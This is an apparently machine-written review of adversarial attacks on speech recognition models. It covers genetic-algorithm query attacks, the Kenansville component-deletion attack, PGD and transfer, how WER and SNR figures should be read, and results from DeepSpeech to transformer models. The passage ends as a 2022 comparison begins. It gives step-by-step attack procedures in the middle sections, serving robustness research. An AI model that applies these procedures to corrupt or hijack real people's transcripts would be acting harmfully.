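# Gradient-free attacks on speech recognisers and why they do less damage to newer models

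## Speech recognisers, attacks without gradients, and how damage is measured

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into text. Today's recognisers are neural networks, and they share a weakness with the networks that classify images. A small, carefully shaped noise added to a recording can make the network transcribe the wrong words while a human listener still follows the speech. Researchers call the altered recording an adversarial example and the added noise a perturbation.

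Most methods of shaping the noise rely on gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each sample of the waveform, that show which way to change each sample slightly to raise the network's error. A gradient-free attack instead tries many perturbations and keeps the ones that do the most harm, or applies a fixed rule from signal processing. These attacks became known for their success against DeepSpeech, a recogniser from 2014, but they do little damage to wav2vec 2.0 (2020) or Whisper (2022).

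The newer models may be sturdier, or the attacks may search poorly and miss weaknesses that a better method would find. There is reason to suspect that poor search is at least partly responsible, because Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, used wav2vec 2.0's gradients to make it output a sentence of their choosing on every recording they tried.

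### From DeepSpeech to Whisper

*Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues at Baidu, 2014) replaced the chain of hand-built stages in earlier recognisers with one network. Its input is a spectrogram, a grid that records how much power the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. The network is recurrent, meaning that it carries information between moments, here both forwards and backwards in time. For every time slice, it outputs a probability for each letter, the space, the apostrophe and a special blank symbol.

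A recording has far more time slices than letters, so something has to merge the labels into text. DeepSpeech does this with connectionist temporal classification (CTC): collapse repeated labels into one, then delete the blanks. In the example that Carlini and Wagner (2018) give in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, the sequence "a a b ε ε b", with ε for the blank, becomes "abb". Many label sequences reduce to the same phrase, and the probability of a phrase $p$ is the sum over all of them:

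$$\Pr(p \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to p} \; \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}$$

Here $\pi$ is a label sequence that reduces to $p$, and $y^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability that the network assigns to that sequence's label at slice $i$. Multiplying these probabilities means that, given the audio, the label at one slice has no influence on the label at another.

*Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) kept the spectrogram, the recurrent layers and CTC, and added convolutional layers before the recurrent ones to process short stretches of sound. The English version outputs letters and the Mandarin version outputs Chinese characters. The names cause some confusion in the attack literature. Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's implementation of the original DeepSpeech, which differs from Baidu's in its input features and recurrent units, but Olivier and Raj describe this attack as one on DeepSpeech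 2.

Encoder-decoder models drop the independence between labels. In *Listen, Attend and Spell* (2015), Chan, Jaitly and colleagues feed a recurrent encoder with filter-bank features, a compressed kind of spectrogram with 40 values for every 10 milliseconds. A separate decoder then writes the transcript one character at a time, and each character depends on the audio and on everything written so far:

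$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_i P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Chan and colleagues observed that a mistake early in the transcript corrupts the predictions that follow, so an adversarial perturbation that spoils one word may also spoil the words after it.

The input became the raw waveform with *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020). The model passes the waveform through convolutional layers that produce one vector about every 20 milliseconds, and then through a transformer, a network in which the representation of each moment can draw on every other moment of the recording. The first stage of training, self-supervised pretraining, needs no transcripts. The researchers hide about half of the time steps and train the network to distinguish the true content of each hidden step from 100 decoys taken from the same recording. In the second stage, they add an output layer and fine-tune the model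 with CTC on transcribed speech, so that it outputs characters as DeepSpeech does.

Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) used the same architecture in *HuBERT* but changed the pretraining task. They first sorted short frames of speech into clusters of similar sounds, then trained the network to predict the cluster of each hidden frame. This model also takes the raw waveform as input and outputs characters through CTC.

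OpenAI's Whisper returned to spectrograms and the encoder-decoder design. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) cut audio into 30-second segments and convert each into an 80-band spectrogram. A transformer encodes the spectrogram, and a transformer decoder generates text tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time, with punctuation and capitals. The supervision is "weak" because the transcripts come from the internet and many contain errors, despite automatic filtering and some manual inspection.

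The models differ at least as much in what they learned from as in how they work.

| Recogniser | Described by | Speech with transcripts | Speech without transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | Hannun and colleagues | selections from sets of 80, 300, 2,000 and 5,000 hours | none |
| Deep Speech 2 | Amodei and colleagues | 11,940 hours (English), 9,400 hours (Mandarin) | none |
| Listen, Attend and Spell | Chan and colleagues | about 2,000 hours of voice searches | none |
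| wav2vec 2.0 | Baevski and colleagues | 10 minutes to 960 hours | 960 or 53,200 hours |
| HuBERT | Hsu and colleagues | 10 minutes to 960 hours | 960 or 60,000 hours |
| Whisper | Radford and colleagues | 680,000 hours, loosely checked | none |

A survey, *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), credits Whisper's large and varied training data with making it robust to background noise, accents and speaking styles. This does not establish that the data also protects Whisper against noise optimised to attack it. Simply comparing Whisper with DeepSpeech cannot settle this, because the two models differ in their input, network and output procedure as well as their training data.

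### What "black-box" covers

The recogniser receives $x + \delta$, where $x$ is the recording and $\delta$ is the perturbation. A targeted attack aims for one particular transcript, such as a command to a voice assistant, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong transcript. Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks on speech mostly uninteresting, since turning "sentence" into "sentense" gains an attacker very little. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) considers an attacker who does benefit from them, a dissident whose phone calls a government transcribes and searches for keywords. The dissident only wants the transcript to be garbled. Almost any wrong transcript is far easier to produce than one specific sentence, so the success rate for one goal is a poor guide to the other.

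Two attacks with full access to the model serve as the standard of comparison. Projected gradient descent (PGD) moves every sample a small step in the direction that raises the model's error, pulls the perturbation back inside a size limit if the step has carried it out, and repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

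$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

where $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the error, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi_{x+S}$ the pull back into the allowed region around the original recording.

The Carlini-Wagner attack is targeted. It uses gradients to find noise $\delta$ that minimises $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x+\delta, t)$, where $\ell$ is small when the output is close to the target transcript $t$, and $c$ weights $\ell$ relative to the loudness of the noise. Each time the attack reaches the target, the attacker lowers the permitted loudness and continues until the attack no longer finds a solution.

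Both are white-box attacks, meaning they compute gradients through the target model itself. An attacker who cannot do this needs a "black-box" attack, a term researchers use for three procedures that have little in common.

One gradient-free approach is to search by querying the model. The attacker submits an altered recording and uses the result to choose the next alteration. Evolutionary search, which includes genetic algorithms, does this with a population of candidate perturbations. It scores each by querying the model, keeps the best, recombines and mutates them, and repeats. In the version that Olivier and Raj ran, the score is the model's error on the correct transcript. Each query gives the attacker far less information than a gradient computation would. A ten-second recording at the usual 16,000 samples per second has 160,000 samples, and one gradient computation returns a slope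 for each of them, while one query returns a single score for the whole candidate. According to Abdullah and colleagues, the genetic attacks of their day needed hundreds of thousands of queries and days of running time for a single recording.

Abdullah and colleagues' own attack, usually called Kenansville, applies a signal-processing rule instead. It splits the recording into components (frequencies, in the best-known version), deletes the weakest ones and turns the rest back into sound. It is based on the idea that recognisers depend on faint parts of speech that people do not need. If the attacker queries the target at all, it is only to decide how much to delete, and this takes fewer than 15 queries. The name comes from a recogniser that transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida.

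The remaining procedure is transfer. The attacker uses PGD or a similar method to compute a perturbation on a surrogate, a model that they control, and plays the result to the target in the hope that both models share the weakness. The attack uses the surrogate's gradients but not the target's. Mądry and colleagues blur the categories by writing of "black box/transfer attacks" and treating transfer as an example of "zero order" attack, in which the adversary can only evaluate the classifier on chosen inputs. Abdullah and colleagues use no surrogate in Kenansville, but they call it "transferable" because the same altered recording fools several recognisers.

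Unlike transfer, query search and signal-processing rules are gradient-free. The distinction matters in practice because the procedures fail for different reasons. A query search fails when the scores give too little information to guide it. Kenansville fails when the recogniser does not need the faint components that it removes, and transfer fails when the surrogate and the target make different errors. A recogniser that resists a genetic algorithm may still be easy to attack with a good surrogate.

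### Word error rate

The usual measure of damage is the word error rate (WER). Line up the recogniser's output with the correct transcript, count the smallest number of word substitutions ($S$), deletions ($D$) and insertions ($I$) that turn one into the other, and divide by the number of words $N$ in the correct transcript:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose a speaker says the ten-word sentence "please send the signed contract to my office by Friday", and the recogniser writes "please lend the signed contact to office by next Friday". It has substituted "lend" for "send" and "contact" for "contract", left out "my" and added "next". That makes four errors in ten words, a WER of 40%.

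WER can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors but do not add to the denominator. If the recogniser transcribes the same ten words as thirteen wrong ones, it makes ten substitutions and three insertions, for a WER of 130%. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2021), a paper on attacks with vocal masks that shares its short title with Carlini and Wagner's, reports that DeepSpeech had a mean WER of 103% under the loudest mask because the output had more words than the speaker had said. A WER above 100% often reflects such extra words rather than a more complete failure to recognise the speech.

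In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants a high WER against what the speaker really said. For a targeted attack, researchers often compute WER against the attacker's chosen sentence, so a lower figure is better for the attacker and 0% means the output matches every word of that sentence. Both kinds of figure can appear in the same table, so a reader needs to know which transcript is the reference.

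WER also doesn't measure changes in meaning. Dropping "not" counts as one error, the same as dropping "the". Writing "don't" where the reference transcript splits it into "do n't" counts as two errors (a substitution and a deletion), although the recogniser got the word right. Radford and colleagues found the formatting problem serious enough to write a program that standardises spelling and punctuation before scoring, which reduced the measured WER by up to 50 percent on several datasets. They also warned that the program might suit Whisper's style better than that of other models. This affects comparisons under attack, since part of a model's WER may come from formatting differences rather than the attack.

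WER degradation is the WER under attack minus the WER on the clean recording, in percentage points, which accounts for errors the recogniser makes without an attack. If the recogniser in the example above had already made one of its four errors on the clean recording, its WER would have risen from 10% to 40%, a degradation of 30 points.

### How loud the noise is

Any recogniser fails if the noise is loud enough, so a WER under attack means nothing without a noise level. The common measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

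$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

The norm $\|x\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared samples and measures the overall strength of the speech. $\|\delta\|_2$ is the same for the perturbation. A higher SNR means quieter noise. Rearranging the formula shows that the noise has $10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/20}$ of the speech's amplitude, which is 10% at 20 dB, about 3% at 30 dB and 1% at 40 dB. Energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, so at 20 dB the noise has 1% of the speech's energy. For Kenansville, the "noise" is what the attacker removed, so 20 dB means that the deleted components held 1% of the recording's energy.

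Papers write this quantity in several ways. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent form, $10\log_{10}$ of the ratio of squared norms. Olivier and Raj print a definition with the 20 inside the logarithm, but this is a slip, since their formula for setting the noise level agrees with the one above.

Carlini and Wagner's decibel measure, however, differs from SNR. It compares the loudest single sample of the perturbation with the loudest single sample of the speech and reports the result as a negative number, so their mean distortion of −31 dB is not an SNR of 31 dB. In a hypothetical example, speech has a typical amplitude of one fifth of its peak, and a steady hiss is added at one tenth of that peak. The hiss measures −20 dB by peaks, but by norms it has half the amplitude of the speech, so the SNR is only 6 dB.

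SNR also depends on how much of the recording it covers. Xie and colleagues perturb a three-second window and measure SNR only there. If the whole recording lasts twelve seconds at even loudness, an SNR of 20 dB in the window becomes 26 dB over the full recording.

SNR is only a rough guide to what a listener notices. By Olivier and Raj's approximate thresholds, noise is acceptable and does not disturb comprehension at 20 dB, and is imperceptible at 30 to 40 dB. But loud speech can hide a noise that would be plain in a pause, and SNR misses this difference because it compares only totals. Xie and colleagues prefer SNR to a limit on each sample because the ear responds to energy, but SNR is itself a ratio of norms and has much of the same trouble. The surest check is to ask people, as Abdullah and colleagues did through Amazon's crowdwork platform. *Audio Adversarial Examples*, the paper on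 vocal masks, had people transcribe the altered speech. Their own WER under the loudest mask was 77%, which makes the recogniser's failure on that speech much less informative.

### Errors added or errors multiplied

With the noise level fixed, one can still compare two recognisers by the errors that an attack adds or by the factor by which it multiplies them. The choice can reverse the ranking. Take two invented models under the same attack at the same SNR:

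| | Clean WER | WER under attack | Degradation | Attacked ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3 |
| Newer model | 2% | 12% | 10 points | 6 |

The older model has the larger degradation, with twenty extra errors per hundred words compared with ten for the newer model, but the newer model has the larger ratio, because its errors grow sixfold rather than threefold. Someone who has to read the transcripts will care about the number of errors, which is lower for the newer model both before and after the attack.

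The ratio is also more sensitive than degradation to small changes in the clean WER. Suppose that one point of each of the newer model's figures came from formatting differences, and a better scoring program removes it. The clean WER falls to 1% and the attacked WER to 11%. Degradation stays at 10 points, but the ratio rises from 6 to 11, even though the attack and the model are unchanged. Recent recognisers have clean error rates of two or three percent on read speech, so almost any successful attack on them produces a large ratio. Xie and colleagues report a "roughly 17-fold" increase on wav2vec 2.0, from 2.05% to 35.63%. If the recogniser had started at 10%, the same 33.6 added points would be a little over a fourfold increase.

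## 2018 to 2021: Attacks without gradients on DeepSpeech and its contemporaries

Many recognisers of the late 2010s first reduced the waveform to mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a short list of numbers for each frame that summarises the shape of its spectrum. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) thought there was no efficient way to compute gradients through this step, even with full access to the model, so they used a genetic algorithm. Carlini and Wagner found a way to compute those gradients in the same month, which removed the original reason for using a genetic algorithm. The method was still useful to attackers who could not see inside the model.

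### Evolutionary search, step by step

Alzantot and colleagues attacked a small network that recognises one-second recordings of ten command words, such as "yes", "no", "left" and "stop". The network gets about 90% of ordinary recordings right. The attacker can read the probability it outputs for each word but knows nothing else about the network.

Suppose the attacker wants a recording of "yes" to come out as "no". The search runs as follows:

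1. Make a population of candidates by copying the recording many times and adding random noise to some of the samples in each copy. The noise affects only the lowest 8 bits of each 16-bit sample, so no sample changes by more than about 1% of the largest value the format can hold.
2. Measure the fitness of each candidate by submitting it to the network and reading off the probability of "no". If the fittest candidate already comes out as "no", stop.
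3. Select pairs of parents at random, with better odds for fitter candidates. The odds of picking a candidate with fitness $s_i$ are proportional to $e^{s_i/T}$, and a lower "temperature" $T$ favours the fittest more strongly.
4. Cross over each pair by mixing the two parents' samples into one child.
5. Mutate the children by adding more random noise with a very small probability, then return to step 2 with the children as the new population.

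The search depends on the attacker seeing the network's probabilities. If a candidate raises the probability of "no" from 1% to 2%, the network still outputs "yes", but the attacker knows to keep that candidate. If the attacker saw only the winning word, the network would give the same answer for every candidate until one happened to change it.

Alzantot and colleagues tried to turn each of 500 recordings into each of the nine other words, making 4,500 attempts of up to 500 rounds. They succeeded in 87% of attempts, with a median time of 37 seconds on a desktop computer. When any wrong word counted as success, they succeeded every time. A rerun in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (2018) gave similar results, with 128 of 1,800 altered recordings (7%) keeping their original label.

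They also asked 23 people to label the altered recordings. The listeners chose the original word 89% of the time and the attacker's word 0.6% of the time. Without a score for the unaltered recordings, it is hard to say how many of the remaining mistakes the noise caused.

### From single words to sentences

A recogniser for whole sentences is a harder target, because it can output millions of transcripts rather than one of ten words. Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018), in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, adapted the genetic algorithm to Mozilla's DeepSpeech. They took 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of read sentences, and tried to make DeepSpeech transcribe each one as two randomly chosen common words.

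Taori and colleagues used the CTC probability of the target phrase as the fitness score. Computing this probability requires the model's logits, its raw scores for every character in every time slice. They acknowledged that a real attacker would usually receive only the text, but their attack still used the logits.

They changed the search in several ways. Mutation added noise only above 7 kHz, where the ear is less sensitive. The probability of mutation $p$ also varied, following the rule

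$$p_{\text{new}} = \alpha\, p_{\text{old}} + \frac{\beta}{|s_{\text{current}} - s_{\text{previous}}|}$$

where $s$ is the best score in a generation, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. When the score stops improving, the fraction becomes large and mutations become more frequent, which helps the search out of dead ends.

Random mutation works poorly near the end of the attack, when only a few samples still need to change. Once the transcript was within two characters of the target, Taori and colleagues switched to estimating gradients. They perturbed one sample slightly, queried the model, and divided the change in the score by the size of the perturbation. Doing this for every sample of a five-second recording would take 80,000 queries, so they tried 100 random samples per round. The attack is still gradient-free in that it never computes a gradient through the network, but it needs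 the model's output scores throughout.

Slides of the same title by Kamsetty, Taori and colleagues show a search that alters a recording of "and you know it" until the recogniser transcribes it as "hello world". The transcript shrinks to "e now", then grows through "elorld" and "heloworld" to the target. The search first makes the recording resemble silence to the recogniser and then builds the new phrase.

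After at most 3,000 generations, 35% of the recordings produced exactly the target phrase. Taori and colleagues also reported an average similarity of 89.25% between the output and the target, but this overstates the attack's success because they divided the number of differing characters, 2.3 on average, by the length of the original transcript rather than the length of the target. If the original transcript has 30 characters and the target is "hello world", which has 11, a recogniser that outputs nothing differs from the target by 11 characters and still scores 63%.

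The attack could also take up to 300,000 queries for one recording, with a population of 100 over 3,000 generations. This fits the "hundreds of thousands" that Abdullah and colleagues attributed to genetic attacks, although they cited Alzantot and colleagues' much quicker attack on single words.

DeepSpeech was easier to attack than usual in this experiment because Taori and colleagues had it follow only the most likely transcript at each step. It normally considers 500 candidates, which makes its output more robust. Even with this advantage, they fell far short of Carlini and Wagner, who had used gradients to reach whole target sentences in every attempt on the same model. The gap between attacks with and without gradients was already wide in 2018, before any of the newer recognisers existed.

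### What a 980% increase means

Khare, Aralikatte and Mani (2018), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*, removed the need for output scores by using only the transcript to guide their search. The search scored each candidate on how far its transcript was from the original one and how close its MFCCs were to those of the original recording. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on both scores, and the search keeps the candidates that no other dominates. This avoids having to decide in advance how to weigh transcript errors against added noise.

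Khare and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech and a recogniser built with Kaldi, an older speech toolkit. They ran at most 50 generations on 100 Common Voice recordings and reported that WER rose by up to 980%.

That percentage is relative to the clean figure. On DeepSpeech, the reported "WER" went from 0.5 to 5.4, an increase of $(5.4 - 0.5)/0.5 = 9.8$, or 980%. On Kaldi it went from 1.0 to 4.68, an increase of 368%. These numbers can hardly be ordinary WERs, since 5.4 would mean more than five errors for every word spoken, and the sample transcripts are about as long as the sentences. They make more sense as the number of wrong words per recording. Khare and colleagues describe outputs as a number of "words away" from a target, and their estimates imply sentences of about five words. On this reading, DeepSpeech went from one error in every ten words to about as many errors as words, which is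 severe damage but an increase of roughly 100 percentage points.

The noise was also fairly loud. Khare and colleagues give no SNR, but they do report the correlation between the original and altered waveforms, which was 0.98 for DeepSpeech and 0.97 for Kaldi. If the noise is unrelated to the speech, a correlation of $\rho$ corresponds to

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

This gives about 14 dB for DeepSpeech and 12 dB for Kaldi, so the noise had between a fifth and a quarter of the speech's amplitude. Both figures are well below the 20 dB that Olivier and Raj treat as acceptable. Taori and colleagues' average correlation of 94.6% converts to about 9 dB, although their noise was less noticeable than noise at that level usually is because it lay above 7 kHz. They list a correlation of 99.9% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which converts to about 27 dB.

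Khare and colleagues played some of the altered recordings to 27 people. More than 80% needed little or no effort to understand them, though 27% said they heard ticks in the background. The listeners averaged 1.5 errors by the same measure when they transcribed the recordings. Khare and colleagues concluded that people noticed no significant difference, but gave no error rate for people transcribing the originals. An average of 1.5 errors in a sentence of about five words would be a lot for clear speech.

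They also ran Taori and colleagues' attack on the same recordings, with target phrases of two or more words. Its outputs averaged 5.0 errors against the target, compared with 1.5 for the better version of their own attack on DeepSpeech. This is much worse than one would expect from Taori and colleagues' own results, perhaps because many of the targets were longer.

Later work improved the search method but did not fix its main drawback. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems* (2022) describes a 2021 attack by Zheng and colleagues that used a more advanced evolutionary algorithm, but still concludes that this family of attacks needs many queries.

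### Kenansville

The usual version of Kenansville, the deletion attack by Abdullah and colleagues, begins with a discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a recording of $N$ samples $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$ as a sum of steady tones:

$$f_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi j k n/N}$$

Here $j$ is the square root of −1, and the size of $f_k$ measures the strength of the tone that completes $k$ cycles over the recording. The attacker sets every $f_k$ whose size falls below a threshold to zero, then reverses the transform to get a waveform of the original recording without its faintest tones.

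A second version uses singular spectrum analysis, which derives its components from the recording itself. Each component can contain several frequencies, so deleting one may not remove any frequency completely.

The attacker chooses the threshold by looking for the smallest deletion that causes any error in the transcript. They submit the altered recording to the recogniser, then delete more if the transcript is still correct or restore some of what they deleted if it is wrong. Each query halves the range of thresholds left to try, so the search needs few queries.

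Abdullah and colleagues tested seven systems. Six were speech recognisers: two from Google (one for clean speech and one for phone calls), Facebook's Wit, Mozilla's DeepSpeech, an open-source Deep Speech 2, and CMU Sphinx, an older system that relies little on neural networks. The seventh, from Microsoft, identifies speakers rather than words. They used recordings of the 1,000 most common English words, along with 240 sentences by 24 speakers from TIMIT, a standard speech collection.

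They compared five of the recognisers on the single words and caused errors in at least 85% of cases on each. DeepSpeech was the easiest to attack and Google's phone model the hardest. They capped distortion at the average squared error that the GSM codec, used in older mobile networks, introduces into a call. This measure does not adjust for the loudness of the speech, so it cannot be converted into an SNR.

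In the sentences, altering a single speech sound could also spoil the words after it. The average sound lasted only 31 milliseconds, and when Abdullah and colleagues deleted half of one sound's components, Wit transcribed "she had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year" as "nope". Vowels were the sounds most vulnerable to the Fourier version. Their web page of samples includes another result, in which "carry an oily rag like that" became "cherimoya drag attack".

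They also reported that recordings made to fool Google's phone model had at least a 42% chance of fooling each of the other four recognisers. But they estimated this by counting the recordings that had at least the average distortion needed to fool each recogniser, without playing the recordings to it. This assumes that a given amount of distortion does the same harm whichever components the attacker removes.

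### Why faint components might matter

Abdullah and colleagues' explanation was that the human brain ignores faint components of a sound when louder ones are present. A network does not ignore them, and it may have learned to rely on any component that helped it predict the transcripts in its training data.

One of their control experiments supports this. They added white noise to 100 recordings of single words and submitted them to Google's recogniser, which got only 35% wrong, even though the recordings scored close to the minimum for sound quality. The choice of components therefore matters, since this loud noise did less harm than removing faint tones.

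Abdullah and colleagues also compared the activity of each layer in Deep Speech 2 on original and altered recordings. The relative difference was greatest in the convolutional layers and fell in the recurrent layers, which can use the surrounding context. They took this to mean that the convolutional layers were the main source of the weakness. The evidence is suggestive at best, because those layers are closest to the altered input and would show a difference even if the network did not rely on the missing components.

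If recognisers learn to depend on faint components, training them on speech that lacks those components should make them more resistant to the attack. Google's phone model, trained on call audio, resisted the attack better than the model for clean speech. Abdullah and colleagues then trained small command-word recognisers on recordings with the faint components already removed. These models were also less sensitive to the attack, but their accuracy on ordinary speech fell from 85% to 78.6% when the training recordings lacked components below 2% of the strongest one, and to 37.8% when the cut-off was 32%.

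The other half of the explanation, that people do not need the faint components, rests on a listening test with 61 participants. Each transcribed a phone conversation of about a minute, parts of which the attack had altered. Average accuracy was 98% on the untouched parts and 90% on the altered parts. Abdullah and colleagues reported no statistically significant difference, because the p-value was 0.024 and they had set their threshold at 0.01 in advance. Under the common threshold of 0.05, the difference would be significant. The test shows that most people could still follow the speech, but not that the attack left comprehension unaffected.

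### Frequency masking

In *Catch Me If You Can*, Wu and Rajan (2022) used a more detailed model of hearing to decide what to alter. The model includes frequency masking, in which a loud sound can make a quieter one at a nearby frequency inaudible. The masking threshold is the level below which the quieter sound can't be heard.

Wu and Rajan calculated this threshold for each short frame of a recording. They then either deleted the masked sounds or raised them to just below the threshold, and left the louder sounds unchanged. Neither method requires queries when the attacker alters every frame. The attacker can also look for the frames that matter most by silencing them one at a time and checking the transcript, which takes longer but leaves more of the recording intact.

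They compared their attack with Kenansville on 200 Common Voice recordings. The table shows the WER under each attack when they altered every frame.

| Recogniser | Kenansville | Masked sounds raised | Masked sounds deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | 39% | 44% | 44% |
| Sphinx | 44% | 47% | 50% |
| Google | 14% | 40% | 38% |

The improvement is small on DeepSpeech and Sphinx but large on Google's recogniser. The comparison omits the WER on clean recordings, so it is unclear how many of these errors the attacks caused.

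Wu and Rajan describe the changes as inaudible, but their sound-quality scores suggest otherwise. They used PESQ, an automatic measure that compares a recording with its original and has a maximum score of 4.5. Their two attacks scored 3.22 and 3.13, and Kenansville scored 3.12, all just above the 3.0 they count as "good".

### Deep Speech 2 at fixed noise levels

Abdullah and colleagues kept deleting components until each recogniser made a mistake. Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* instead fixes the noise level and gives the resulting WER for Deep Speech 2. Armory is a software toolkit that researchers in a US defence programme on AI robustness used to test attacks and defences. In *Perceptual-Based Deep-Learning Denoiser as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems*, Sreeram, Mehlman and colleagues (2021) ran Kenansville on Armory's version of the model at more noise levels,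 using LibriSpeech audiobook recordings.

The table gives the WER without any defence. PGD here is untargeted and works on ordinary single-channel audio.

| SNR | Noise energy relative to speech | Kenansville (Sreeram and colleagues) | Kenansville (Armory) | PGD (Armory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 10% | 83.4% | – | – |
| 15 dB | 3% | 56.5% | – | – |
| 20 dB | 1% | 27.7% | 27% | 46% |
| 25 dB | 0.3% | 14.8% | – | – |
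| 30 dB | 0.1% | 11.4% | 11% | 46% |
| 40 dB | 0.01% | – | 10% | 33% |
| No attack | 0 | 9.9% | 10% | 10% |

Kenansville adds 17 percentage points to Armory's WER at 20 dB, but only one point at 30 dB and none at 40 dB. It does severe damage at 10 dB, but Sreeram and colleagues point out that a listener would almost certainly notice that much distortion.

Deep Speech 2 was vulnerable to PGD at 30 and 40 dB. PGD added 36 points at 30 dB, and at 40 dB it did more harm than Kenansville did at 20 dB, with a hundredth of the noise energy. Armory ran PGD on 100 recordings and Kenansville on 1,000, so the figures are not perfectly comparable, but the different sample sizes can't explain such a large gap.

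PGD probably could have done more damage, because it made no use of the extra noise allowed at 20 dB, where its WER is the same as at 30 dB. Armory's tests also included a targeted version of PGD that pushed the model towards a random sentence. Measured against what the speaker had really said, it produced a WER of 102% at 30 dB. The untargeted figure of 46% is therefore closer to a minimum for the damage an attacker with gradients can do.

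If Kenansville does no damage to a newer recogniser at 30 or 40 dB, that is little evidence that the model is more robust, because the attack did almost no damage to Deep Speech 2 at those levels either. It can only separate old models from new ones at about 20 dB or louder. The evolutionary attacks of 2018 don't show that quieter noise would have been enough, since their reported correlations imply even louder noise, at roughly 9 to 14 dB.

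The high success rates that Abdullah and colleagues reported are consistent with this. They counted any transcription mistake as a successful attack, and on recordings of single words, one mistake makes the whole transcript wrong. One wrong word in a 20-word sentence would also count as a success but add only five percentage points to the WER.

### Deep Speech 2 and Espresso

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) compared Deep Speech 2 with a newer recogniser, a transformer encoder-decoder built with the Espresso toolkit. They trained both models on the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech, without adding noisy copies of the recordings. Any difference between them must therefore come from the design or the training method rather than the amount of speech.

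All of their attacks used gradients from the target model, including PGD with seven steps and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step. They capped the noise's peak amplitude rather than its level relative to the speech (SNR). If the waveform runs from −1 to 1, the speech has a typical amplitude of 0.05, and the noise reaches the cap at every sample, a cap of 0.001 gives an SNR of about 34 dB and a cap of 0.01 gives about 14 dB.

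| Largest change to any sample | Deep Speech 2, FGSM | Deep Speech 2, PGD | Espresso, FGSM | Espresso, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 10.9% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 0.0001 | 14.5% | 15.2% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 0.001 | 34.6% | 46.4% | 10.2% | 7.9% |
| 0.01 | 77.9% | 97.5% | 65.3% | 22.6% |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 111.5% | 108.0% | 97.3% |

Espresso was more robust to small perturbations. With perturbations limited to 0.001, PGD added 35.5 points to Deep Speech 2's word error rate but only 3.5 to Espresso's. At a limit of 0.1, both models failed completely.

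Part of Espresso's advantage came from a weak attack. On Espresso at a limit of 0.01, PGD reached only 22.6% while FGSM reached 65.3%, although PGD should do at least as much damage because it has more steps in which to find harmful noise. Żelasko and colleagues traced this to label smoothing, which trains the model to give most of the probability to the right symbol and a little to every wrong one. When they retrained Espresso without it, PGD reached 58.6% at the same limit and FGSM only 22.2%.

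It is fairer to compare the models under whichever attack does more damage to each. At a noise level of 0.01, Deep Speech 2 then loses 87 points and Espresso 61, a much smaller gap than under PGD alone. At 0.001, Deep Speech 2 loses 35.5 points and Espresso about 6, or about 7 without label smoothing. Espresso's advantage at low noise levels therefore does not depend on label smoothing or on which of the two attacks is used.

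Żelasko and colleagues also ran a longer targeted attack that tries to hide the noise beneath the speech. Measured against the attacker's sentence, the WER was 5.1% on Deep Speech 2 and 4.0% on Espresso, so the attacker controlled nearly every word on both. However, the search began with a noise limit of 0.01 on Deep Speech 2 and 0.75 on Espresso, which gave the attack on Espresso far more room for noise at the start.

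All of these attacks used gradients, so the comparison doesn't show how Espresso would fare against Kenansville or a genetic algorithm. The following year, Olivier and Raj ran both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks on transformer models.

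## 2022: The same attacks on seven newer models

Several years after the first attacks on DeepSpeech, most papers still tested new attacks on the same one or two early models. Olivier and Raj ran the same set of attacks, with the same settings, on seven newer recognisers. They used pretrained recognisers from SpeechBrain, an open-source speech toolkit, and released their attack code, which other researchers have since used on other models.

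The seven results come from only four encoders with separate origins, because some of the models share parts. Two are encoder-decoders, one with a transformer and one with long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, a common recurrent design. Both were trained with a CTC loss on the encoder as well as the usual loss on the decoder, so Olivier and Raj could also test each encoder alone, reading its text through CTC, as a separate model. The other three are versions of wav2vec 2.0: a base network fine-tuned on 100 hours of transcribed speech, the same base network fine-tuned on 960 hours, and a larger network fine-tuned on 960 hours.

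According to Olivier and Raj, every model was trained on the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech audio, although the 100-hour model was trained on most of it without transcripts. Using the same audio removes a difference that confounds any comparison of DeepSpeech with Whisper. They also ran every model without an external language model, so nothing outside the network corrected its output.

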